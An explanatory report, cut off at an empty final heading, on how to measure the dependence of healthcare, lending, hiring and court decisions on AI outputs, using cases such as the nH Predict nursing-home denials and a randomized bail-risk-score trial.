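# Measuring How Far Healthcare, Credit, Hiring and the Courts Depend on AI

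## What it means for a decision to depend on AI

Hospitals decide which patients need urgent attention, and insurers decide which care to pay for. Lenders, employers and judges make similarly important decisions about loans, jobs and liberty. Software now supplies part of what these decision-makers see: a score, a ranking, a classification, a recommendation or a piece of draft text. Any of these is an "AI output". A decision depends on AI to the extent that an AI output shapes it, or that the institution could no longer make the decision without one. Measuring this dependence means measuring several quantities separately, because an institution can score high on one and low on another.

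### Four typical uses

Many American hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient's condition is getting worse, most commonly the Epic Deterioration Index. At Stanford University Hospital, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the software recalculated each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 minutes using 31 clinical measures in the electronic record. A score of 65 triggered an alert but did not order treatment. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, a study of the system, reports that the alert started a joint routine among nurses and physicians. Health insurers also use predictions, such as how many days of nursing-home care a patient will need.

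In lending, the typical output is a credit score, a number calculated from a person's borrowing record. The lender uses it in underwriting, which means deciding whether to lend and on what terms. Often the lender rejects applicants who score below some cut-off and uses the scores of the rest to set their interest rates.

An employer with thousands of applications for one post may use software to rank them, and a recruiter then reads from the top. In the courts, a pretrial risk score estimates how likely an accused person is to be arrested again or to miss a hearing, and the judge sees it before deciding on release. A judge may also start from a summary or draft order that a language model wrote. According to *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of research papers, evaluators usually test the hiring and risk tools by checking whether the rankings match past hiring decisions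 and later job performance, and whether the risk scores match actual re-arrests. Those tests measure how good the output is but not what the recruiter or judge did with it.

### One decision, from data to appeal

In 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman from Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. Ross and Herman (2023) reported her case for the health news outlet STAT. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired a company called NaviHealth to manage nursing-home care. NaviHealth's prediction tool, nH Predict, uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of 6 million earlier patients, then estimates the patient's length of stay. It estimated that Walter would need 16.6 days.

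A NaviHealth medical director cited that number when asserting that she had recovered too much to meet Medicare's coverage criteria. The insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes from the same month put her pain at the top of the scale and recorded that she could not dress herself, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. Walter appealed, and more than a year later a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid.

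Dependence can enter at each step of a sequence like this, and the most obvious step, where a reviewer accepts or rejects the output, comes fairly late. It can start with the data. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that health records often lack information about a patient's support at home. A reviewer who relies on a prediction from those records is therefore relying on the same incomplete information.

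It can also enter through timing. Ross and Herman found that NaviHealth told its care coordinators to schedule their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the tool projected. Under that arrangement the prediction fixes when a human being looks at the case, and it fixes the question as well, which becomes why this patient should stay longer than expected. Gloria Bent, whose husband was recovering from brain surgery, said NaviHealth phoned her with a discharge date before the nursing facility's staff had even evaluated him. (The company says its policy is to run the tool after that evaluation.)

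A decision can also depend on AI through the file the reviewer reads. Mello and colleagues worry that when AI tools assemble the evidence and write the summary, the medical reviewer starts with a preconceived idea of the right answer. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses the term "agenda control" for the general pattern of AI systems shaping the alternatives that reach a human decision-maker.

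Management can make a decision depend even more on an AI's projection. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020, the year after Walter's denial. For 2023, NaviHealth set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, or about four hours for a projection as long as Walter's. Case managers could still recommend more time, and a physician still made the final decision, but former employees told Ross and Herman that case managers could lose their jobs for missing the target.

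The last place is the appeal, which patients file for only a small fraction of denials. Mello and colleagues cite a study of private Medicare plans in which nearly 82% of appeals succeeded. That figure probably overstates the error rate among all denials, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A successful appeal also doesn't prove that software caused the denial. Insurers wrongly refused claims long before they had AI, and a reviewer working without nH Predict might have refused Walter's claim too.

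NaviHealth says the tool is a guide for caregivers and families and plays no part in coverage determinations. Families suing UnitedHealth allege that it overrode physicians' decisions. In March 2026 a federal magistrate judge ordered the company to produce documents, siding at least partly with the families on six of seven categories of request, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The case had not gone to trial by that September, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until October 14 to disclose their experts. Neither side disputes that staff used the tool, but they disagree about how much it affected coverage decisions, and people outside the company have had very little evidence on that question.

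### Five properties

"Dependence" covers five properties, which the nursing-home example helps to tell apart.

| Property | Definition | What one would count for nursing-home stays |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of decisions in a sector in which someone uses an AI output at any stage | Stays for which staff ran a prediction |
| Influence | The share of decisions that would have come out differently without the AI output | Stays for which payment would have ended on another day |
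| Deference | A human reviewer's tendency to accept AI outputs, including wrong ones | Projected dates that physicians accept although the medical notes contradict them |
| Lack of fallback capacity | A shortfall in the volume and quality of decisions the institution could still make if it withdrew the AI system | Stays that staff could not review properly with the tool switched off |
| Concentration | The degree to which many institutions rely on the same few models or suppliers | Insurers that buy predictions from the same company |

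Coverage and influence are fractions of the same total, so influence can never be larger than coverage, but it can be far smaller. Suppose two lenders each handle 10,000 applications a year. The first uses an AI score for every application, but its loan officers would have made the same decision without it in 9,900 cases, so its coverage is 100% and its influence is 1%. The second uses a score only for 500 borderline applications, and the score changes the decision in 400 of them, so its coverage is 5% and its influence is 4%. Ranking the lenders by how often they use AI would put the first far ahead, even though AI changes four times as many decisions at the second.

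How often an AI tool is used can differ from how much it influences decisions. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) ranks the ways a state agency could use AI in deciding unemployment claims by their probable influence on the outcome. Text recognition, which turns a scanned form into readable text, ranks near the bottom. It is close to universal in many states, but an official who read the paper form would nearly always make the same decision. Document summaries, grouping of similar cases, fraud flags and preliminary decisions rank higher, and full automation ranks highest. A fraud flag may be applied to only a few claims and still determine their outcome. For example, Michigan's system falsely accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and some reported fines as high as $100,000.

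Deference can be measured only where a person reviews the AI's output, so it is undefined under full automation. This matters for record-keeping because an agency with no human review will report no overrides, as will one whose reviewers accept every output. Even where reviewers exist, the override rate (the share of AI outputs that they depart from) is hard to interpret. If a tool is wrong 2% of the time and a reviewer overrides 2% of its outputs, the reviewer may be catching every mistake, or may be missing every mistake and overruling correct outputs.

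An organization can lose its fallback capacity even when a tool works very well. A hospital with an accurate deterioration alert, and nurses who respond sensibly to it, may after some years have stopped training new nurses to do the older manual checks and cut the staff hours those checks needed. This dependence would not show in the daily record, and would become visible only when the system failed or the supplier withdrew it. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require having kept the expertise and institutional knowledge.

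Unlike the rest, concentration does not show up in any single institution's own files. NaviHealth handled approvals for UnitedHealthcare, Humana and several Blue Cross Blue Shield plans. Even if each insurer relied only moderately on the tool's predictions, a flaw in the tool would reach patients of all of them at once.

### Dependence is not the same as harm

The five properties don't measure whether the AI output is any good. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports a trial of CONCERN, a warning system that uses patterns in nurses' monitoring of patients. Staff in 37 hospital units used its hourly scores while 37 other units gave usual care. Patients in the units with the tool had a 35% lower risk of death and a 24.9% higher risk of an unanticipated transfer to intensive care. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better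 Decisions and Save Lives* describes a similar pattern in a study of real-time alerts. Patients in units that received the alerts were more likely to get early heart and circulation drugs and less likely to die within 30 days. Such warnings are meant to influence decisions, and they can save patients only by doing so.

Conversely, a hiring tool may be badly biased but do little damage because recruiters ignore it. Roughly speaking, accuracy and bias describe what is wrong with an output, while coverage, influence and deference determine how many people the fault affects. Estimating harm requires both kinds of information.

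Low dependence on AI doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Martin and colleagues note that nearly half of the denials in the American food-assistance program in 2022 were wrong decisions by human officials or lacked proper notice. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online essay, similarly argues that many proposed measures of AI adoption do not separate uses that give people more power from uses that take it away. This criticism is fair, so a high reading on any of the five properties is a reason to look closer before judging whether the dependence is good or bad.

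### What counts as AI

How much consumer lending appears to depend on AI varies with the definition of AI. Lenders refuse applicants with low credit scores whether or not the scores count as AI. The FICO score, the best-known American credit score, dates from 1989, and lenders had used statistical scoring for decades before that. If such scores count as AI, consumer lending has depended heavily on AI for a generation or more, and newer models have changed the method more than the degree of dependence. If only recent machine-learning systems count, the industry's dependence appears to have started from almost nothing a few years ago.

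In medicine, it is also hard to say what counts as AI. The examples of predictive AI in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) include the Wells' Criteria for blood clots in the lung and qSOFA, a sepsis score that a doctor can work out without a computer by adding one point for each of three bedside signs. The Epic Deterioration Index is a form of logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, and researchers who study it call it artificial intelligence. In insurance, KFF, a health policy research organization, notes in *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) that rule-based decision trees were approving treatments well before the current tools arrived. KFF also describes a federal case against a claims administrator that allegedly used an automated process, which may not have involved AI, to deny claims in bulk without individual review.

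A narrow definition would leave out that last case, though to a patient it looks much like the practices that worry people about AI. A very broad one would include the postal service, which has used text recognition since 1965. It is probably sensible to count systems by function, including anything that scores, ranks, classifies, recommends or drafts for a decision about a person, and to record the technique in a separate column. Readers could then apply their own definition of AI and see how the totals change. A definition that changed as the label "AI" became more or less fashionable would ruin comparisons over time.

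### Why researchers have asked for measurement

Mello and colleagues write that there is little concrete evidence of how much insurers use AI. They want regulators to require insurers to disclose which tools they used, how they applied them and what resulted. Without this information, neither a patient nor a supervisor can tell whether a prediction was only one input to a decision or determined it outright.

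*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and legal systems have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need officials who can use discretion or refuse an order. As AI takes over more of that work, institutions need people less, and people lose a form of influence they never had to exercise deliberately. Each replacement may look reasonable to the institution that makes it, so the loss could go far before anyone noticed. The paper therefore calls for ways to detect and measure it.

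The metrics that "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests include the "fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems", the amount of unsupervised spending by AI, and the role of AI systems in legal processes, policy-making and security forces. The paper does not build any of these metrics. It also leaves open how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, and at what thresholds human influence becomes critically compromised.

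The share of decisions made primarily by AI is hard to measure, mostly because "primarily" is ambiguous. At NaviHealth, a physician made the final decision on every denial, so one researcher could put the share at zero, while another could put it close to 100% because of the 1% target. Two people counting the same files would get the same number only if the proposed fraction came with something like the distinction between coverage, influence and deference.

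Later work has only partly filled the gap. The *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, by the same researchers, informally collects warning signs such as Albania's appointment of an AI system as a government minister, and a third-party website, *Tracking AI Influence*, gathers indicators from different fields. Experiments do measure individual reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such studies, lists measures including how often people agree with the AI and how often they switch their answer. But most participants are online crowd workers, who don't have a caseload or a manager with a target to meet.

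Moon and Boudreaux, writing for the research institute RAND in April 2026, found no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making. They propose tracking decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome. They would measure how these coalitions are distributed, how small the smallest ones are, and whether they consist of humans or AI systems. This approach works best where power is formal, as in a vote. A physician whose signature the rules require belongs to the decisive coalition even without reading the file.

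## How many decisions AI touches

Coverage is the share of decisions in which someone uses an AI output. It has to be calculated for one kind of decision, in one place and period. For hospital admissions, it would be the number of admissions in a year in which staff used an AI output, divided by all admissions that year.

Hardly anyone publishes AI's coverage, meaning the share of decisions it touches. Most published figures count hospitals, banks, doctors or pieces of software instead, and they can differ greatly from coverage. Suppose 71 of 100 equal-sized hospitals use a prediction tool, each in 10% of its admissions. The adoption rate is 71%, but coverage is 0.71 × 0.10, or 7.1%. If the same hospitals started using the tool for every patient, coverage would rise tenfold to 71% with no change in the adoption rate.

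When institutions differ in size, coverage can also be higher than the adoption rate. Suppose one hospital has 91,000 admissions a year and nine others have 1,000 each. If only the largest has the tool and uses it for every admission, adoption is 10% and coverage is 91%.

Researchers count institutions mainly because it is easy. They can sample from a list of hospitals or banks, and one well-informed manager can answer "do you use AI?" in a few seconds. Measuring coverage requires records that link each AI output to a particular decision, and many institutions either don't keep such records or leave them with the software supplier.

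### Choosing the unit

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for ten posts. An AI filter rejects 900 of them, and recruiters read the other 100 and hire ten people. The employer can truthfully say that people made every hire, but the filter made 900 of the 990 rejections, or 91%.

Counting one decision per applicant avoids the problem. Each of the 1,000 applicants got a yes or a no, and the filter sorted all of them, so coverage is 100%. The ten who got jobs count too, because they reached a recruiter only after the filter let them through.

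Decisions are harder to count in hospitals because a single stay contains hundreds of small ones. Stanford's software recalculates each patient's deterioration score every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, so a count of scores would be enormous and fairly meaningless. Counting patients is more sensible, but it requires a definition of "using" the score. Suppose the software scores all 1,000 patients on a ward in a year, staff open the score for 300 of them, and an alert sounds for 60. Coverage is 100% if use means that the software scored the patient, 30% if staff must have opened the score, and 6% if an alert must have sounded. The 30% is closest to the ordinary meaning of use, although a nurse who leaves a patient alone because no alert has sounded is also relying on the software. Hospitals could avoid disputes over the definition by publishing all three numbers.

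### American hospitals

The American Hospital Association runs a survey of hospitals' information technology, which the US government has funded since 2008. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the answers for 2024. It defines predictive AI as statistical analysis or machine learning that classifies people or gives them a risk score. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzes the 2025 round, which also covered generative AI (software that writes text). HIT Consultant (2026) reports the result of a separate American Medical Association survey of 1,692 doctors, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses.

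| Share using AI | Who or what the survey counted | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | Hospitals with predictive AI built into the electronic health record | April–September 2024 | Chang and colleagues |
| 57% | Hospitals with predictive AI built into the electronic health record | April–October 2025 | Richwine and colleagues |
| 69% | Hospitals with predictive AI, built into the record or separate | April–October 2025 | Richwine and colleagues |
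| 77% | Hospitals with generative AI | April–October 2025 | Richwine and colleagues |
| 81% | Hospitals with any AI | April–October 2025 | Richwine and colleagues |
| 81% | Doctors who use AI professionally | January–February 2026 | HIT Consultant |
| 27.6% | Health care and social assistance businesses | September–October 2026 | Kent Applied |

The drop from 71% to 57% in the top two rows is largely or entirely due to a difference in method. Chang and colleagues left out hospitals that answered "don't know", while Richwine and colleagues counted them as not using AI. If 60 hospitals answer yes, 20 no and 20 "don't know", the adoption rate is 75% by the first method and 60% by the second. Measured consistently, use of predictive AI had risen the year before, from 66% of hospitals in 2023.

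Even within the 2025 survey, the answers are slightly inconsistent. When asked which types of AI they used, 1,605 hospitals reported predictive AI. But 1,712 ticked at least one predictive use on a separate list, such as forecasting which inpatients will get worse. So at least 107 hospitals reported a predictive use without reporting any predictive AI. Perhaps they were using generative tools for those purposes, or the person filling in the form didn't think of an old risk score as AI until it appeared on a list. The questionnaire counts even models without machine learning as AI, such as APACHE IV, a severity score for intensive-care patients.

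The low figure from the business survey is compatible with the high ones from hospitals because the survey's "health care and social assistance" category also includes dentists, small clinics and day-care centers, and each business counts once regardless of size.

In 2024, 96% of hospitals with more than 400 beds used predictive AI, compared with 59% of those with fewer than 100. Large hospitals treat more people, so the share of patients who were in a hospital with such a tool was probably higher than the 71% of hospitals that used one. The survey didn't measure how many of those patients the tools affected.

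Hospitals that used AI reported an average of 9.4 uses from a list of 16. The most common, at 73% of all hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. About 70% used AI to predict inpatients' risks, 55% to help interpret medical images, 53% to predict things like missed appointments, and 41% to recommend treatments. A hospital counts as an adopter whether it uses AI only to schedule appointments or to recommend treatments.

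The American Hospital Association's (2026) questionnaire for 2026 improves on this a little. For a handful of tools, including sepsis warnings and software that flags bleeding on head scans, hospitals must state whether the tool is in routine use or still in a pilot. The questionnaire still doesn't ask about the share of patients. That seems like a missed opportunity, because it does ask what share of their models hospitals have development and testing information for, with answers from "all" to "none", and a similar question about patients would add only one line.

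Commercial surveys need more caution, since small changes of wording can double a figure. HIT Consultant cites one in which 80% of health systems were "exploring, piloting, or implementing" generative AI for billing and collecting payments in 2025. In a more recent survey, 37% were using it for this work. HIT Consultant also cites a Deloitte survey in which about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in some areas and 2% did so across the whole organization. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026) reports that 75% of 120 health systems were already using at least one AI application. HIT Consultant describes the same 75% as systems that have adopted AI or plan to.

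### British banks and insurers

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how financial firms treat customers, have surveyed the UK financial industry about AI four times. The Bank published the latest results in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) on October 26, 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded were using AI. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the share at 75%, compared with 58% in 2022. The regulators warn against treating these figures as a like-for-like trend, because the mix of firms and the scope of the survey changed.

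The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025, with a different sample from the Bank's, in which only 21% of financial and real estate firms had adopted AI. It attributes much of the gap between the two figures to firm size, since large firms across the economy were more than twice as likely as small ones to use AI. The 21% is the better guide to the typical firm, but the Bank's higher figure is probably better for questions about customers, because a bank with ten million customers should count for more than a mortgage broker with fifty.

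The Bank and the FCA also ask how much the software does by itself, which few other surveys do. In 2024 they asked 118 firms about their use cases, the separate purposes for which a firm applies AI. About 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making, and 2% were fully autonomous. Others were semi-autonomous, meaning that the software decides routine matters and people oversee critical or ambiguous ones. The semi-autonomous share is unclear from reports of the survey. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* puts it at 24% of the 55%, which would be about 13% of all use cases. The summary in Financial Institutions News can also be read as 24% of the total.

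For 2026, DIGIT reports figures for AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps. These count firms, specifically the 105 that completed the full survey:

- 80% had agents that support human decisions.
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within fixed rules.
- 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents that start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time.

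The 2% from 2024 and the 2% from 2026 measure different things, so they don't show whether anything changed. The 2024 figure is a share of use cases, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms and covers only agents. A firm with a single autonomous agent among 200 AI systems would count toward the 2026 figure.

Neither year's numbers measure how many decisions the systems make. A model that checks millions of card payments a day for fraud counts as one use case, and so does a trial in which six employees draft letters with a chatbot. Many use cases also have little to do with customers. Firms rated 62% of use cases as low importance in 2024, and operations and IT accounted for about 31% of AI systems in 2026.

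The most relevant result for lending is that no more than 9% of firms expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as approving customer outcomes, even within the coming year. Firms that don't use agents may still automate loan decisions, because a conventional credit-scoring model is not an agent and can settle an application in seconds.

### Employers and the 75% claim

Articles about job-hunting often claim that AI screens about 75% of applications. The number seems to come from two older ones, neither of which measured the share of applications that AI screens.

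Two claims about hiring software use the figure 75%. The first is that software rejects 75% of résumés before a human sees them. It goes back to Preptel, a company that sold help with getting résumés past such software and closed in 2013. Preptel never published a study to support it. The second claim spread through news coverage of *Hidden Workers* (2021), a report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues at Harvard Business School and Accenture. Journalists wrote that 75% of American employers used résumé-scanning software. This figure is the share of employers that use an applicant tracking system, a database in which a company stores and searches its applications.

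Converting a share of employers into a share of applications requires knowing how many applications each employer gets. Large companies get the most and nearly all have a tracking system, so the share of applications that pass through one may well be above 75%. The share that AI scores or ranks could be much lower, because many systems only store documents or apply a rule that a clerk could apply, such as removing drivers who have no license. But Fuller, Raman and colleagues surveyed 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, and more than 90% said their companies used recruiting software to make a first selection or ranking. Whether that software counts as AI depends on the definition, but it meets the functional test of scoring, ranking or classifying people.

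Surveys that ask directly about AI give smaller numbers, and these shrink as the questions get more specific. In the Society for Human Resource Management's *2025 Talent Trends*, 43% of American organizations used AI for some personnel task. Of those, 51% used it in recruiting, and 44% of the recruiting users had it screen résumés. Roughly 10% of organizations therefore used AI to screen résumés (0.43 × 0.51 × 0.44). Headline writers tend to use the 43% figure, which includes companies that only use a chatbot to write job advertisements.

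### Judges and court staff

Surveys of courts mostly cover individuals' use of AI at work. UNESCO published one in 2024, with responses from 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff in 96 countries. Of these, 44% had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for their work. Respondents volunteered, and a few hundred people across 96 countries can't represent the world's courts.

Researchers at Northwestern University used a better sampling method for their 2026 survey of US federal judges, drawing names at random, but only 112 judges replied. About 60% of them had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only a little over a fifth did so weekly or daily.

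The gap between those two shares is a reason for caution about counts of users, which include both a judge who once asked a chatbot to explain a technical term and a judge who uses one to draft every order. Neither survey gives the share of cases in which judges used AI.

Surveys like these could also miss older tools. A judge who sees a pretrial risk score at every bail hearing may not think of it as AI and may say they don't use AI, even though coverage of release decisions in that court would be close to 100%. For pretrial release, sampling case files and counting how many contain a score would be better.

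### Surveys, compulsory reports and public registers

Most of the evidence so far comes from voluntary surveys, and their weakness is nonresponse. In the 2024 hospital survey, the response rate was 51%. The true adoption rate for predictive AI would have been about 36% if none of the hospitals that didn't respond had it, and about 85% if all of them did. The true rate is surely nearer the middle of that range, and the researchers adjusted their estimates for differences in size, ownership and region. But such adjustments can't correct for hospitals that ignored the survey because they had no predictive AI to report. The British survey has the same weakness. Its 2026 round was voluntary, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Whittaker, 2026), a law firm's notice urging firms to take part.

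Better survey questions would help even if answering them were voluntary. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers the percentage of staff who use AI and how frequently firms use it. These measures don't count decisions, but they come closer to it than a head office's yes-or-no answer about whether the firm uses AI.

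Mandatory reporting can provide a nearly direct measure of coverage, as American mortgage data show. Under rules that took effect in 2018, larger mortgage lenders had to file a record for every application. If the lender evaluated the application with an automated underwriting system, which recommends whether a loan qualifies, the record had to include the system's name and result. The share of applications with a named system is very close to coverage. The published data include the system's name but omit its recommendation, so outsiders can study coverage but not how often lenders followed the advice.

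The mortgage rules also have gaps. They don't cover credit cards or car loans, and lenders don't have to report AI they used earlier, for example to decide whom to send an offer. Any duty to report "AI" risks giving firms a reason to call their software something else, but the mortgage rules largely avoid this by describing what the system does. Duties to report AI remain uncommon. Even among financial supervisors, most AI reporting is voluntary, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025).

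American federal agencies publish an annual public inventory of their AI uses, and the one for 2024 listed more than 1,700. Each entry describes a use and its purpose, which helps journalists and claimants find out whether an agency has a particular kind of system. Like the British use cases, the inventory is a poor measure of coverage, because a tool that handles a million benefit claims gets one entry, the same as a tool that sorts a small office's mail. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Because it applies only to the executive branch, it doesn't cover the federal courts or private hospitals, lenders and employers.

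Britain's counterpart is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that central government departments must fill in for tools with a significant influence on decisions that affect the public. The Government Digital Service publishes it (Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The template has a field for how often and on what scale officials use the tool. If departments always gave a number there, along with the total number of decisions of that kind, readers could calculate each tool's coverage. The register would still depend on departments to recognize which tools qualify and file the records. When a department has no records, readers can't tell whether it has no qualifying tools or failed to file them.

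### Chatbots that no employer records

All of these methods rely on an institution knowing what its staff do. A doctor who is unsure about a dose can type the question into a chatbot on a personal phone, read the answer and write the prescription. The hospital has no record of it, and its chief information officer, who normally fills in the survey, can honestly report that the hospital has no such tool.

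Use of this kind is probably common. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a survey in which physicians' use of AI rose sharply during the year, with many using it to review medical literature and make clinical decisions. Some of that will be software their employers bought, but surveys of doctors rarely count it separately. In UNESCO's survey on courts, 44% of respondents had used AI for work, but only 9% reported that their organization had issued guidelines or offered training on it. Much of this use presumably happened without any institutional arrangement, let alone a log.

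Asking the people affected doesn't reliably show how many decisions AI touches, because many of them don't know. *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center survey in which nearly half of American adults did not know whether anyone had used AI in their care. Crick makes the same point about applications and benefits, where a person may never learn that AI materially influenced the result.

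Employers could monitor their networks, which would detect chatbots on office computers but miss those on private phones. Strict monitoring might even push more of the use onto phones. Asking staff anonymously about particular decisions is more promising. A general question such as "Do you use AI at work?" would measure how many people have used AI, including those who tried it once, rather than how many decisions it touched. A hospital could instead pick one patient at random from each doctor's list at the end of a shift and ask whether the doctor had consulted any AI tool about that patient, including on a private device. A few hundred answers, weighted for the length of each doctor's list, would give the hospital a rough estimate of coverage that included use missing from its records.

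## How far AI outputs change decisions

Suppose a loan officer approves an applicant whose file contains a favorable AI score. The score influenced the decision only if the officer would have refused the same applicant had the file been identical but for the score. Measuring influence therefore always means comparing the decision someone made with the one they would have made without the AI output.

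Statisticians write the two possibilities as a pair. For case i, let Yᵢ(1) be the decision with the AI output and Yᵢ(0) the decision without it, with 1 standing for approval and 0 for refusal. Influence is the probability that the two differ:

influence = P(Yᵢ(1) ≠ Yᵢ(0))

Most studies look only at decisions made with an AI tool and estimate how far its output changes them. Multiplying that estimate by the share of a sector's decisions made with the tool would give its influence across the sector.

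The officer decides each case only once. If the officer saw the score, the file contains Yᵢ(1), and better record-keeping can't recover Yᵢ(0) because that decision never happened.

Almost any AI output will slightly change a decision about an amount, such as a credit limit or a prison sentence. An analyst can therefore either count only changes above a stated size, for example 30 days of a sentence, or report the average size of the change regardless of direction.

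### Why a randomized trial gives only a range

A randomized trial can estimate the average effect of showing officers the AI output. A lottery selects half of the applications, and officers see the output only for those. The two halves otherwise differ only by chance, so the difference between their approval rates estimates the effect. This difference can be much smaller than the share of decisions the output changes, because refusals that become approvals cancel out approvals that become refusals.

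Suppose officers approve 600 of every 1,000 applications without the AI output and 620 with it. All three rows below fit that result.

| | Approved either way | Refused either way | Flipped to approval | Flipped to refusal | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest possible changes | 600 | 380 | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| A case in between | 550 | 330 | 70 | 50 | 12% |
| Most possible changes | 220 | 0 | 400 | 380 | 78% |

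In the middle row, the output changes the result for 120 people, but the approval rate moves by only 2 percentage points. A lender that looked only at its approval rate would conclude that the software had little effect on its decisions.

The limits of 2% and 78% follow from the approval rates with and without the output. Let a be the share of decisions that the output changes from refusal to approval, and b the share it changes from approval to refusal. In the trial, a − b is 2 points, so influence, which is a + b, equals 2 points plus twice b. The share b can be as low as zero and no higher than 38%, the share of applications that officers refuse when they see the output. Influence is therefore between 2% and 78%. In general, if p₀ is the approval rate without the output and p₁ the rate with it, influence is at least the difference between p₀ and p₁, and at most the smaller of p₀ + p₁ and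 2 − p₀ − p₁.

These limits are a version of the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) explains that randomization doesn't narrow them, because it provides no information about how the two outcomes are related in the same person. A trial with a million applications would estimate the 60% and the 62% more precisely but still leave a range of 2% to 78%.

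The paper also notes that both ends of the range require extreme conditions. The figure would reach 78% only if the output reversed every refusal and most of the approvals, which is hard to believe of any real tool. But the trial's averages can't rule this out, so narrowing the range requires more data or an assumption.

It is still worth using a lottery to decide which cases get an AI output. If staff choose, they may pick the doubtful cases, and then the cases with an output differ from those without one from the start. *Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (2026) derives bounds for that situation and shows that they reduce to the classical ones when the choice is unrelated to how the case would have turned out.

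### Hiding a risk score at random

The best-known trial of this kind took place at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a lottery determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. This tool calculates pretrial risk scores from a person's age and criminal history. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail, which the person must deposit to get out of jail, or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

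An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the risk assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. It also found some signs that opposing effects were canceling out. The assessment may have made the judge more lenient toward women at all risk levels and stricter toward men with high scores.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used updated interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge imposed cash bail in 238 of the 943 cases without the assessment (25.2%) and in 243 of the 948 cases with it (25.6%). By the formula above, the assessment changed between 0.4% and 50.9% of decisions, a range so wide that it is nearly useless as a measurement.

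Splitting the cases by what the formula recommended shows two opposite shifts that nearly cancel in the total. When it recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 14.9% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 11.4% after seeing it. When it recommended cash bail, the rate rose from 43.3% to 51.6%. Calculating the limits separately for the two groups and then averaging them raises the lower limit from 0.4% to about 5% and leaves the upper limit at 50.9%.

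The range narrows much further if we assume that seeing a recommendation sometimes changes a judge's decision to match it, but never changes a decision that already would have matched. Influence then equals the rise in the share of decisions that agree with the recommendation. In Dane County that share rose by 5.6 percentage points, from 69.9% to 75.5%. The standard error was 2.0 points, so the data are consistent with a true rise of about 2 to 10 points.

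The assumption is reasonable here but not certain. A judge who thinks the formula is too harsh might react to a cash-bail recommendation by looking harder for reasons to release the person. Even so, one decision in 20 is a much better guess than the estimate of one in 250 based on overall bail rates.

The trial could also understate the tool's influence if the judge learned from it. After seeing a few hundred assessments, a judge may be able to guess the hidden ones and may let those guesses influence decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues have to assume that assessments shown in earlier cases don't affect decisions in later ones, and they restricted the data to first arrests to make this more plausible.

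The study also found that the recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. A tool can therefore change a fair number of decisions without improving them.

*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This seems right for overall detention rates. The tools could still change the outcome for many individual defendants, because a tool that changes many decisions in both directions can produce the same average as one that changes few.

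### Recording the decision before and after

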